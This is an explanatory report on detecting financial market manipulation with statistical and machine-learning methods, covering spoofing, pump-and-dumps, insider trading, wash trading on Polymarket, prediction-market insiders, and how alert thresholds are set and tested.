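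The expiry calendar may explain much of the result. At least 17 of SEBI's 18 days were expiry days, and Bank Nifty options then expired about once a week. A rule that flagged every expiry day would have raised about 42 alerts in the test and found at least nine of the ten SEBI days, about as good as the autoencoder. The comparison of seven models did not include such a rule. Delta also moves faster near expiry even without manipulation. Chen and Hybinette matched the ten days with ten others that had similar volatility, the same weekday and the same distance to expiry, and found that Delta still moved differently on SEBI's days. But they chose the matching days only from days without an alert, which made days with fast-moving Delta less likely to be included.

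Two of the ten test days, 8 May and 10 July, involved the alleged selling near the close. Each of the five models that failed to flag all ten days missed exactly one of these two. On 10 July the index was nearly flat in the last hour. According to SEBI's records, which identify traders, the firm accounted for more than 35% of all trading that hour in futures on the index's stocks. A price chart shows nothing unusual when heavy selling stops a price from rising.

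### Why market states did not help

Chen and Hybinette tried to reduce false alarms by accounting for market states, since fast movement is expected in a volatile market. They fitted a hidden Markov model with four states to the 2022 index data, using measurements such as the size of each price move and the recent volatility. Scoring each state with its own autoencoder cut alerts from 41 to 26, but the detector found only seven of the ten days. Blending the scores according to the probability of each state produced the same daily decisions as the plain autoencoder.

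The days that the separate autoencoders missed include 19 June, which had the fastest average Delta movement of all 455 trading days in 2023 and 2024. Its footprint was certainly large enough to detect. The autoencoders probably missed it because a strong push in the index itself puts the market into a volatile state, and the autoencoder for that state was trained on violent movement.

A manipulator can also choose a volatile day to hide their trading. After the index opened sharply lower on 17 January 2024, heavy buying could look like bargain hunting, and the later fall could look like a continuation of the morning's selling. SEBI calculates that this was the firm's most profitable day, but it ranks only 28th of the 455 days by Delta movement. Across the 18 days, profit and speed were only weakly related, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

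### The same pattern in US shares

Chen and Hybinette also tested the idea on the thinly traded US shares in the SEC's complaint against Harsh Patel. Shares have no Delta, so they tried two substitutes, how fast the share price moved and the shape of its movement. The shape score is high when the price rises over ten minutes and loses the gain within five, and it gives more weight to minutes of heavy trading.

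For two shares, ARQQ and ACY, they measured the chance that each score would be higher on a random day of alleged manipulation than on a random other day. Guessing would give 0.5. The speed score was close to 0.5, because a few ordinary orders can move the price of a thinly traded share a long way in a minute. The shape score reached 0.91 for ARQQ and 0.81 for ACY. On 8 October 2021, the shape score for ARQQ peaked at 14:33, the minute when Patel began to sell, according to the complaint.

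ACY was harder. On the day the complaint describes in detail, the score peaked outside the period of alleged manipulation. A rally that spring in shares popular on social media also produced many innocent price rises and falls of the same shape. A version of the score that ignored trading volume did better, at 0.87, but Chen and Hybinette had committed in advance to the volume-weighted version and reported both.

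A wider test used 22 measurements and more of the shares in the complaint. An autoencoder flagged 30 of 31 alleged days with a precision of 52%. The test had only 49 other days, so flagging every day would have given a precision of 39%, which makes the 52% hard to compare with the lower precision in the Indian result. Adding market states caught the remaining alleged day but raised the false positive rate from 57% to 71%.

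### Detectors for order books

Layering can be over in less than a second, so a detector that looks at minutes will miss it. Poutré, Chételat and Morales (2024) present a detector for order book data in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in High-Frequency Markets*. According to the abstract in *Publications and ongoing projects*, a list from the Montreal business school ESG UQAM, a Transformer autoencoder first compresses short sequences of the order book. A second model then learns what compressed normal sequences look like and scores new ones by how much they differ. The researchers tested the detector on data from five NASDAQ shares, into which they had inserted layering, pump-and-dumps and quote stuffing (flooding an exchange with orders to slow other traders down), all modelled on real fraud cases. They reported better detection than any earlier method, although the detector had no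 prior knowledge of the patterns.

Lin and Yang retested the design, which they call JFDS, on their own simulated layering. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for models trained only on normal data.

| Final detector | Raw data | After the JFDS autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.163 | 0.252 |
| Isolation forest | 0.101 | 0.232 |

Compressing the data first clearly helps, especially for the isolation forest, though precision stayed below 25% with either detector.

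Spoofers can make their orders harder to detect by spreading them over several prices, which is called layering. When Lin and Yang put the spoof orders at one price instead of five, five of the six networks they tried scored higher. JFDS rose from 0.260 to 0.308 with hand-made measurements as its only input.

DeLise had something rarer, real frauds. The operator of Montreal's derivatives exchange supplied a month of order book updates for one futures contract from October 2017, 5,220,091 rows in all, of which 293 carried a fraud label. The exchange had been working with a relative of the one-class support vector machine, in which a neural network φ maps each row to a point and training pulls all the points towards a centre *c*:

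minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

A row's score is its distance from *c*. Frauds scored about 1.5 times as high as other rows on average. That is little help in practice, because ordinary rows vary too and only about one row in 18,000 is a labelled fraud. In a plot of the results for the part of the month held back for testing, the frauds were near the middle of the main cluster, meaning the network treated them as normal.

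DeLise then added a term that pushed the labelled frauds away from the centre. This raised the ratio to as much as 3, and the frauds ranked higher in all six trials. Lin and Yang also found that a few labels help a detector that learns mainly from ordinary trading. The Montreal test doesn't show how well the method would work on another contract, and its 293 rows from one month may come from only a handful of schemes.

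### Rare trading and manipulative trading

An anomaly score measures how rare something is, and DeLise warns surveillance teams that a high score alone is not evidence of a crime. Zaman, Ohi and colleagues (2026), in *A Clustering-Based Framework for Identifying Suspicious Trading Patterns in Capital Market*, show how easily a high score can be mistaken for such evidence. They used k-means to group about a million daily records of share prices, volume and number of trades from the Dhaka Stock Exchange into five clusters. They took the 5% of records farthest from their cluster centres and kept those with a price change above 10% or unusually heavy trading. This left 2.02% of the records, about 20,600.

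A second set of rules then labelled the flagged records by offence. A record was labelled "spoofing" if volume and the number of trades were very high while the price moved by less than 5%, and 51% of the flagged records met this test. But daily records contain no orders, so they can't show spoofing. A day on which two large funds traded a share with each other through their brokers would fit the rule too. The first step also always flags the farthest 5% of records, even in a market with no manipulation.

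Zaman and colleagues had no confirmed cases, so they judged the model by its silhouette score, which compares how close each data point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the others. They got 0.561 on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests fairly distinct clusters but doesn't show whether anybody broke the law. *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical and Machine Learning Models for Outlier Detection* (2025) compared detectors on bitcoin order books in a backtest, which replays past data to see how a trading strategy would have done. An order book can predict prices for many innocent reasons, so a good backtest result doesn't show that anybody broke the law either.

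Anomaly detection methods can perform poorly when tested on labelled data. *DeepTrust* (2022) describes an evaluation by Ahmed and Uddin of clustering methods and support vector machines on financial anomalies, in which none beat a random classifier.

A detector can also make the opposite error and miss manipulation because it is common. For example, a detector trained on the contracts Coscia traded during his ten weeks of spoofing might have learned to treat his orders as normal.

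### Measuring the mechanism instead

One way to narrow the gap is to measure something that manipulation requires. The shape score does this for pump-and-dumps, since the manipulator has to push the price up and then sell.

Li and colleagues detect spoofing without labelled examples by treating orders as particles. An order's mass is its size, and its velocity is the distance from the outer edge of a price band to the order's price, divided by the length of the time step. Its momentum is its mass times its velocity. When a trader cancels the order, it moves back to the edge, so its momentum has the opposite sign. They ignore the busy area around the best prices and add up the momentum in the next band out, where there is little other activity and a decoy order can still mislead people. A spoof order appears there as a jump in total momentum that soon reverses.

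For example, suppose the best bid is $20.00 and the busy area is ten cents deep, so the next band runs from $19.90 down to $19.80. An order for 5,000 shares at $19.85 arrives within a tenth of a second. Its velocity is $0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5, and its momentum is +2,500. Cancelling the order adds −2,500. On both LUNA and bitcoin, the method detected manipulation better than a standard test that flags values many standard deviations from the average.

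The observer chooses the depth of the busy area by hand, and this determines which orders are checked. This version would ignore the spoof orders in the opening example, because they stood at $19.99, one cent below the best bid. Li and colleagues found hardly any spoofing in bitcoin, which could mean that there was little of it or that it happened too close to the best price to be detected.

Fabre and Challet instead test whether each order would be profitable as a spoof. Their neural network uses recent orders to predict the probabilities of different price movements over the next second. They use it to calculate what a trader with a genuine order on one side of the book would expect to gain from the price movement caused by a large order on the other side, minus the expected loss if the large order trades.

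In a simplified example with invented numbers, a trader has 500 shares to sell and is considering a decoy order to buy 5,000. Placed four cents below the best bid, the decoy would raise the price by one cent, which is worth $5 on the sale. It has a 0.2% chance of trading, which would cost $150, so the expected loss is $0.30 and the expected profit is $4.70. Placed at the best bid, the decoy would raise the price by 1.2 cents, worth $6, but its 10% chance of trading makes the expected loss $15. Only the order four cents away would be profitable, so only that one gets the label.

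The label doesn't depend on how unusual the order is, so a spoofer can't avoid it by spoofing every day. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* had earlier taken a similar approach, working out a spoofer's best strategy without labelled examples. But many honest orders also sit where a decoy would work, which is presumably why 31% of the large bitcoin orders in Fabre and Challet's data got the label. Their calculation identifies an opportunity to spoof. Whether the trader took it depends on what the same trader did on the other side of the market and how quickly the order disappeared.

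### Context and peers

Outside events explain many anomalies. In the Bank Nifty test, the two highest-scoring alerts not on SEBI's list fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's general election results were coming in. A surveillance system with a calendar of elections, company results and expiry dates can attach the event to the alert, or compare an expiry day only with other expiry days.

The second option leaves little data to learn from, because a year of weekly expiries supplies only about 50 days. It can also hide manipulation. Expiry days attract manipulators because a small move in the index then determines what the options pay. If somebody manipulates the market on a quarter of those days, the detector's baseline for a normal expiry day includes the manipulation. Attaching the event to the alert as a note for the analyst is safer than letting it cancel the alert.

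A share's movement can also be judged against other shares. *DeepTrust* names contextual anomaly detection as an alternative to looking for plain outliers. One form predicts each share's movement from similar shares and scores the difference between the predicted and actual movement. If a bank's shares rise 6% while other banks' shares rise 5.5%, only half a percentage point is unexplained. A smaller rise of 3% while the others fall 1% leaves four points unexplained.

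The same reasoning applies to traders. Suppose one trader cancels 97% of the shares entered and another cancels 85%. The broker's customers cancel 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the first trader looks more unusual. But the first is a market maker, and market makers at this broker average 96% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The second is a pension fund, and pension funds average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Compared with its peers, the market maker is less than one standard deviation above average, while the pension fund is 6.5 above.

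The FCA compared the Mizuho traders with everyone else who placed large orders in the same futures contract, and the difference in cancellations was large enough to help prove the case. A comparison within the desk would have shown three people behaving much alike. The JPMorgan metals traders who testified that colleagues had taught them to spoof would also have looked normal if compared only with their own desk. Peers should therefore come from other firms, so a trading venue or regulator is better placed than a broker to make the comparison.

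## Detecting insider trading and accounts that act together

Some abuse looks ordinary even when compared with the trading of well-chosen peers. An insider's purchase before a takeover bid may be one small order that executes immediately, and two accounts that wash trade with each other may look like two active traders. To catch either, a detector has to compare accounts with one another or link them to people and events.

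### Buyers who arrive before a takeover bid

Takeover bids suit the search for insider trading because they have a public date and usually push the price up, so investigators know roughly when an insider would have bought. Ravagnani, Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection*, looked for such buyers before five Italian bids. They used anonymised data on daily trading by about 2.25 million investors in 286 Italian stocks from January 2019 to September 2021. Consob, Italy's market regulator, collected the data, and some of the researchers work there.

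For each investor in the target company, the researchers keep a running daily total of shares bought minus shares sold. The reports don't show what anybody held beforehand, so every position starts at zero. They then divide each investor's positions by the largest one, ignoring its sign. Someone who buys 50 shares and someone who buys 50,000 on the same day therefore have identical curves, which don't show which of them stood to make a large profit.

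The main example is IMA, a maker of packaging machines, whose shares rose 13.16% when a bid became public on 28 July 2020. Principal component analysis compressed each investor's 149 daily positions into 16 numbers, then rebuilt the positions from those numbers and 16 patterns shared by thousands of investors. If someone who has never traded the share buys once, their position stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. The shared patterns may reproduce that jump badly. If the rebuilt position on the day of the purchase is 0.7, the error is 0.3.

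A large error isn't enough. The method flags an investor who meets all of these conditions:

- The rebuilt position is wrong by at least 0.13 on some day. The researchers chose 0.13 because the investors' largest errors form two humps, and the dip between them is there.
- That day falls in the month before the bid.
- The investor traded on three days or fewer, or the day isn't one on which a crowd of investors had their largest errors. For IMA, a crowd means 158 or more.
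- The investor was a net buyer by the day of the bid, with a position that had grown by more than half of its largest size.

The crowd condition exists because investors react to public events at the same time. On 17 April 2020 IMA's price rose 7.4%, and more than 1,300 investors had their largest error that day, presumably because they were responding to the price rise.

The method flagged 1,246 of IMA's 13,225 investors. It is unlikely that one investor in eleven knew about the bid, so an investor's rank matters more than whether they were flagged. Investors rank higher if their error is larger and fewer others had errors on the same day.

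| Target company | Investors | Flagged | Percentage flagged | Of the top 100, also flagged by an older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | 13,225 | 1,246 | 9% | 99 |
| UBI | 31,970 | 1,801 | 6% | 100 |
| Panariagroup | 1,068 | 232 | 22% | 91 |
| Carraro | 4,500 | 537 | 12% | 99 |
| MolMed | 11,976 | 1,121 | 9% | 41 |

The older method, from the same group, uses k-means clustering on two measurements of each investor's trading and flags people who move into the most profitable cluster just before the bid. The two methods mostly agree. Of the 500 highest-ranked IMA investors, the older method missed 49, and 46 of those had bought once on 26 June, three days before the month under investigation began. Most of the investors whom only the older method flagged had sold again before the announcement, which an insider would have little reason to do. The methods disagree on MolMed, and the researchers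 attribute this to the choice of investigation period.

But agreement between the methods can't show that either finds insiders. Both look for people who start buying shortly before a bid, so both will flag someone who bought after reading takeover rumours and a fund manager who thought the share was cheap. The researchers had no labels for individual investors, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall. They describe the method as a proof of concept that Consob does not use in its investigations.

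A more accurate model of trading is not necessarily a better detector. For IMA, the deepest autoencoder rebuilt the curves most accurately, but the investors flagged by the older method had errors only 10% larger than everyone else's. With the simplest autoencoder, which rebuilt the curves least accurately, the gap was 21%. A network that can rebuild unusual curves well has smaller errors on them, which makes them harder to detect. For UBI, though, the deepest network tested had both the most accurate reconstructions and the largest gap.

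An investigator can start with the names at the top of the ranking. EU law requires a company to keep a list of the people with access to inside information about it, so a regulator can check those names against the list, and then against relatives, colleagues and phone records.

### What labelled insider transactions can show

In the US, directors and senior officers have to report trades in their own company's shares. These reports are a natural place to look for unlawful trades, though most of the trades are lawful. Neupane and Griva (2024), in *A Random Forest approach to detect and identify Unlawful Insider Trading*, trained models on sets of 320 and 3,984 transactions, labelled partly by hand. They expanded an earlier study's 26 measurements to 110 and found that those describing ownership and governance were among the most useful. Their best model classified 96.43% of transactions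 correctly, including 98% of the unlawful ones and 95.47% of the lawful ones.

If all of these figures come from the same test, nearly two in five of its transactions were unlawful. The share in real filings would be far smaller. If 100 of 100,000 transactions were unlawful, a model with the same error rates would flag 98 of them, along with about 4,500 lawful ones.

The labels are also a problem, because whether a director's sale is illegal depends on what the director knew at the time, and data on the company, the share price and the director's job don't show that. The model learns only which transactions resemble those someone has labelled unlawful. This can help investigators decide which filings to read first, but it can't establish a breach. The model also misses people who don't have to file their trades, such as a relative who buys shares on a director's tip.

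### Networks and closed groups

To find accounts that work together, software can turn trade records into a network. Each account is a point, a line joins any two accounts that have traded with each other, and the line's weight is the amount they traded. Most accounts on a busy exchange trade with many others, because the exchange matches orders and traders can't choose whom they trade with. A group of accounts that trade almost only with one another is therefore unusual.

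The simplest suspicious pattern is a circle of trades. If A sells 1,000 shares to B, B sells them to C and C sells them back to A, the exchange reports 3,000 shares of volume, but nobody's position has changed. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) uses a program to search for such trades. The program finds groups of accounts in which tokens can pass from any member to any other through trades, keeps the groups that recur unusually often, and looks within a time window for sets of trades that leave every member's position almost unchanged.

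Real schemes often don't form a closed loop of trades. An outsider's order may arrive between the two orders of a planned trade and execute against one of them. A chain of trades may start with a purchase from an outsider and end, many accounts later, with a sale to another outsider.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, therefore drop the requirement that trades form a circle. They studied Polymarket, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which wallets (accounts identified by a string of characters) traded with each other. Polymarket didn't check who owned the wallets and charged no trading fees. Some users expected it to give out free cryptocurrency tokens based on past activity, which gave them a reason to fake activity.

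The method starts from the fact that wash traders want their money back quickly so they can use it again. Each wallet gets a starting score, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, with a drop of 99.5% from the peak counting as closed. The software then repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

score = ½ × (starting score + average score of the wallets it traded with)

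The average gives more weight to the wallets that a wallet traded with more. Suppose wallets A and B are wash traders that always close their positions and trade only with each other. Both start at 1 and stay there. A market maker also closes its positions and starts at 1, but its customers buy and hold, so they start at 0. If the market maker and these customers trade only with each other, the market maker settles at 0.67 and the customers at 0.33. The calculation therefore separates the market maker from A and B, even though all three started with the same score. Wash traders still score high if they sometimes trade with others. If A and B each do a tenth of their trading with outsiders who score 0.2, they score 0.93.

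The software flags a trade when both wallets reach a threshold. For each market, it uses the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 at which suspected wallets trade least with other wallets. If more than 10% of the suspected wallets' volume is with other wallets at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market.

In a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1% and 1.5%, this method picked out five of 453 wallets. Those five accounted for 56.8% of the shares traded. Two of them, MAY175 and MAY176, had passed the same 7,291.07 contracts back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until another trader's order took one side of a trade.

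### How much of Polymarket's volume was fake

Sirolly and colleagues classify 24.2% of the volume as likely wash trading, across 29 billion contracts traded between November 2022 and 12 October 2025. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

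These percentages are based on the number of contracts traded, not their dollar value, and the two can differ greatly. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts worth only $2.6 million, because each cost a fraction of a cent. Contracts this cheap let traders inflate the count for little money, and the method flagged 98.5% of the contracts in this market.

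The total also depends on the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.99 for every market gives 18.0%, and 0.9 gives 29.2%. The researchers call their figures estimates because no list of proven wash trades exists to check them against. Fortune (2025) also stressed that the figures are estimates.

Wallets sometimes send money directly to each other, which suggests a common owner. The scores don't use these transfers, so they provide a partial check. One wallet sent about $5,000 to each of six others, and following the money from there led to a network of 1,028 wallets that together traded $407 million and lost only $511.31. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within that network. It flagged only 8.7% in a group of 890 wallets that traded in triangles, because some triangles never closed, which lowered the whole group's scores. It flagged none of the trading in another group, whose central wallet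 always held a few thousand contracts and so never closed its position.

Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged no wash trading in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 US presidential election. Those markets may still have had some, because no threshold separated suspects from other traders well enough for the method to flag anything. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up around a third of volume in the presidential market. Sirolly and colleagues also ran a version of Victor and Weintraud's search on the same records. It found only 26.5% of the volume that their own method flagged, while their method found 80.5% of the volume that the search flagged.

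Estimates for other markets vary even more. Cong and colleagues, whose work Sirolly and colleagues review, compared trade sizes on regulated and unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges and estimated that wash trading made up over 70% of volume on the unregulated ones. They had no trader identities, so they had to assume that honest trade sizes follow the same patterns on both kinds of exchange. Aloosh and Li used leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, and found that trades with the same account as buyer and seller made up 1.4% of volume. These are certainly wash trades, but the figure excludes wash trades between different accounts held by the same trader.

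Requiring stronger evidence can sharply reduce the number of cases identified. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes), followed a broad search with three further tests of transaction records. It found strong evidence for 1,014 events, 31% of those first suspected.

### Borrowed and stolen accounts

A group can also push a price up without its members trading with each other. In a pump-and-dump, the organiser may use nominee accounts, which belong on paper to friends, relatives or paid strangers, so that one person's buying looks like that of many people. The useful network here links accounts that share something, such as a phone number, bank account or device, or that act alike, such as by repeatedly buying the same obscure share within minutes of each other.

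Stolen accounts are harder to link because the owners are real customers who have never met. Their personal details have nothing in common, and each account may have years of honest trading behind it.

In 2025 thieves stole the passwords of brokerage customers in Japan through fake login pages and malicious software, then used the accounts to push up the prices of thinly traded shares. Japan's Financial Services Agency counted more than ¥500 billion of unauthorised sales and purchases from January to May. That total includes both the sale of a victim's existing shares and the purchase of new ones, so the victims lost much less than that.

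Suppose five of a broker's customers buy shares in a small company on a normal day, and one morning 40 do so within 20 minutes. A popular online post could cause that, but it is a poor explanation if 35 of the 40 have just sold everything else they owned and 30 logged in from a device they had never used before. This pattern is visible only across accounts, since individual customers do change phones and sell their holdings. The broker can calculate all three numbers from its own records if its trade surveillance team can see the login data, which often belongs to the cybersecurity team.

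The broker will probably still not find the manipulator, who may have bought the small company's shares weeks earlier through another firm. The exchange has records of who sold into the sudden demand, at least by member firm, but no login records. Tracing the whole scheme requires combining the two sets of records, and the theft may be in one country and the profit in another. Speed also matters more than in most surveillance, because a broker that reacts within minutes can freeze accounts before the thieves spend the money.

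### Insiders on prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket are now the most public test of insider detection. Many of their contracts concern decisions that a few people know in advance, such as a military strike or an appointment. In the US, the Commodity Exchange Act applies when such contracts trade on an exchange regulated by the CFTC (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*).

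The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, looked for insiders in 400,000 settled Polymarket markets by studying longshot bets, meaning bets of at least $2,500 on an outcome priced at 35% or less. Overall, 14% of the longshots won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. If prices had been fair, at most about 35% of the military and defence longshots would have won, so someone betting in those markets probably knew more than the prices reflected.

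The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) covers 78,496 longshot bets, counting money placed within an hour as one bet. It sorts the 12,355 wallets that placed them into four kinds: 7,761 Small Fish, 3,278 Whales (high-volume traders), 760 Bots (wallets that seem at least partly automated) and 556 Orcas, its candidates for insiders. An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshots. The 152 Orcas it found in military markets had won more than $8 million.

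According to the group's announcement, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. They earned an average return of 132%, while Whales lost 2% and Bots lost 1%. Gillison reports for Reuters that the military Orcas had an average win rate of 97.2%.

The win rate and the return are much weaker evidence than they look, because winning is part of the definition of an Orca. Suppose 1,000 people with no inside knowledge each open an account, place one longshot bet and then stop. At the overall win rate of 14%, about 140 of them would win, and each winner would look just like an Orca, with a new account and a perfect record in a single type of market. Only about one person in 360 would win three independent bets in a row by luck, so the number of bets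 behind each record matters a great deal. The bets must also be independent, because one lucky guess that a strike will come this week can win separate bets that it will happen by Friday, by Saturday and by Sunday.

A well-informed outsider would be even harder to distinguish from an insider. Somebody who spends every evening tracking military aircraft on public websites might bet only on military markets, bet heavily, and usually win. So might a newcomer who copied an Orca's bet. The group found that Whales and Bots tended to follow Orcas in military markets, and copying a public bet is legal. An older account with some losses would suggest skill, but a skilled bettor's account can also be new.

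The definition also misses some suspected insiders. Prosecutors say Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, made $400,000 by using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Gillison reports that his wallet is not among the 152 because he built up his position more slowly. The excess of wins in military markets is therefore good evidence that insiders are trading there, but much weaker evidence against any particular wallet.

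Researchers don't have the powers needed to identify the owners. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective traced money to and from the Orcas, but could often follow it only as far as a company that pools the funds of thousands of customers. The company may know who the customer is, but an investigator needs a subpoena to find out.

### What the platforms have referred

*Polymarket referred dozens of possible military insider trading cases to DOJ* (Cohen) reports that a senior company official told CNN that Polymarket had referred dozens of the accounts in the August report to the Justice Department before the report appeared. By the end of that month, the company said it had referred more than 100 cases to law enforcement, according to *Polymarket Puts Surveillance Controls on Display before US Midterms* (Chepkova, 2026). Polymarket says it uses machine learning alongside blockchain analysis and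 public sources, but we can't tell from the total how many referrals came from a model.

Kalshi, its main US rival, says it opened more than 150 insider trading investigations in the first quarter of 2026, blocked more than 100 attempted trades and referred at least 20 cases to law enforcement. WHYY's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports these figures, which do not show how many traders were proven insiders. The CFTC had brought charges in at least three cases by late August, according to Gillison.

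In October, Kalshi began looking into a handful of small bets that correctly named Katie Zacharia as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). A search that starts at $2,500 could easily miss bets like these. The bets could also be innocent, since in a market with many candidates somebody will often have a few dollars on the winner. Unlike Polymarket's international exchange, Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, so it can check whether any of the winners work at the White House or know somebody who does.

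## Setting alert thresholds and testing whether a detector works

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before an analyst looks at the case. If the threshold is too low, analysts spend their days on innocent trading, and if it is too high, they never see much of the manipulation. Because manipulation is so rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

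### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a broker scores 50,000 accounts on each of the month's 20 trading days, for a total of 1,000,000 account-days. The account's owner was manipulating the market on 100 of them, a base rate of 0.01%. The detector has a recall of 90% and flags 1% of innocent account-days, which is its false positive rate.

It will flag 90 of the 100 manipulative account-days and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are real, so precision is 0.9%. In general:

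precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Even if the detector caught all 100, precision would rise only to 1.0%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double it, to 1.8%. To reach 50% precision at the original recall, the broker could have only 90 false alarms. That means a false positive rate of 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009%, which is 111 times lower than the original rate.

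A vendor could still advertise the original detector as 99% accurate. Rohit Jain, an engineer at the compliance software company Theta Lake, warns buyers about such figures in RegTech Analyst's *The truth about AI false positive reduction*. He advises them to ask what the test data contained and how common misconduct is in real records.

A false positive rate also means little unless we know what counts as one case. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that Nasdaq's old surveillance system raised about 1,000 alerts a day in US shares, and that investigators confirmed only a fraction of them. Nasdaq was monitoring about 17.5 million trades a day, so there was one alert for every 17,500 trades. But if those alerts concerned 1,000 different shares out of, say, 8,000, the system was flagging one share in eight every day.

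Firms seldom publish alert counts, but ION, a trading software company, describes a large European bank whose system raised about 360,000 alerts in a year. The bank reported about 2,400 of them to regulators, or one in 150. The table shows some of the types. Front running means trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price move it will cause.

| Type of alarm | Alarms in a year | Reported to regulators | Share reported |
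|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | about 68,700 | 277 | 0.4% |
| Front running (three alarm types) | 9,272 | 0 | 0% |
| Spoofing | about 5,000 | 193 | 4% |
| Marking the close | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9% |
| Wash trades on own account | 979 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Pump-and-dump | 285 | 14 | 4.9% |

The last column only approximates precision, because a report to a regulator records a suspicion and the bank may have closed some real cases without reporting them. More recent figures cover only reports. The FCA received 3,806 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2025, 82% of them about insider dealing, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. At the European bank, insider trading made up 12% of the reported alarms. One possible reason for the difference is that a single episode of manipulation can set off several types of alarm, which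 makes counts of alarms and cases hard to compare.

### Choosing the threshold

The broker can trade recall for precision by moving the threshold. The first row of this table shows the detector above, and the other rows use invented but plausible figures.

| Score needed for an alert | Real cases found, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 2,000 | 3.4% |
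| 0.9 | 50 | 300 | 14% |
| 0.97 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The simplest method is to set the threshold by how many alerts the analysts can review. If they can manage 2,100 a month, the threshold is 0.7. Chen and Hybinette expect firms to use their detector this way, ranking the days by score and reviewing as many as the team has time for. But the threshold then depends on the staff budget. A team that can review only 350 alerts will miss half of the manipulation and won't be able to tell from its own figures. Under UK rules, surveillance should suit the scale and nature of a firm's business, so a firm can't defend a high threshold just by pointing to a small team.

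The other method picks the threshold with the lowest total cost of misses and false alarms. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 100. The 0.7 threshold then costs 2,000 for the false alarms and 30 × 100 for the misses, or 5,000 in total. The totals are 10,999 at 0.5, 5,300 at 0.9 and 7,030 at 0.97, so 0.7 is the cheapest of the four. If a miss cost only 50 units, 0.9 would be cheapest, and if it cost 1,000, 0.5 would be.

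The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alert when:

chance of manipulation > 1 / (1 + R)

With *R* at 100, any case with more than about a 1% chance of being real is worth reviewing. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 20 real cases and 1,700 false alarms, so 1.2% of the extra alerts are real and the change is just worthwhile. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds 20 real cases and about 8,000 false alarms, so only 0.25% of the extra alerts are real and the change isn't worthwhile. The rule works only with true probabilities, so a firm that trained its model on rebalanced data has to correct the scores first.

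Nobody knows *R* very well. A firm spends analysts' time on every false alarm, but a miss costs it money only if a regulator finds out, and other traders bear the rest of the loss. A firm that considered only its own costs would therefore set the threshold too high. The fines are also sometimes small. NICE Actimize's *Markets Surveillance Cloud Case Study*, a 2017 brochure from a surveillance vendor, mentions an $800,000 fine on a large bank whose thresholds were unlikely to detect misconduct.

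That bank's system raised an alert when an order exceeded a set percentage of a share's average daily volume, and it used the same percentage for every share. If the percentage was 25%, any order for more than 2,500 shares would trigger an alert in a stock that trades 10,000 shares a day, but a manipulator could order 12 million shares without an alert in a stock that trades 50 million. Separate thresholds for each group of shares solve this problem, and the FCA encourages firms to tailor their alerts. It also warns that tailoring can make an individual alert more likely to go wrong, since each extra setting has to be chosen correctly and tested.

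### Testing on later data

The firm will use the detector on future trading, so a fair test imitates that. The developer trains the model on the oldest records, sets the threshold on later ones and tests on the most recent, as Chen and Hybinette did.

Splitting the records at random is easier but makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose one spoofing episode fills 30 overlapping windows, and the developer puts a random fifth of all windows in the test set. About 24 windows from the episode go into training and six into the test set, so the model can score well by recognising an episode it has already learned. ION tested its classifier on random splits of the bank's alarms. The data for each alarm include how many alerts the same client has set off, 448 in ION's example, so the model may partly have learned which clients the bank tends to report.

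The developer also has to fix the threshold before looking at the test labels. Otherwise, the developer can always set it just below the lowest score among the known cases and report a recall of 100%. Trying many detectors and reporting only the best one can also inflate recall. Suppose a test has ten known cases and a developer tries 20 detectors, each with a true recall of 50%. If their results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will find eight or more cases.

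The test needs to compare the detector with a simple rule, because a complicated model is worth using only if it does better. In the Bank Nifty test, flagging every expiry day would have done about as well as the autoencoder. A firm that already has a rule-based system can run the new detector alongside it and review the alerts that only one of them raises. Nasdaq did something like this in 2019, when it added a deep-learning system and kept the old one, partly because manipulators might learn what the new system misses.

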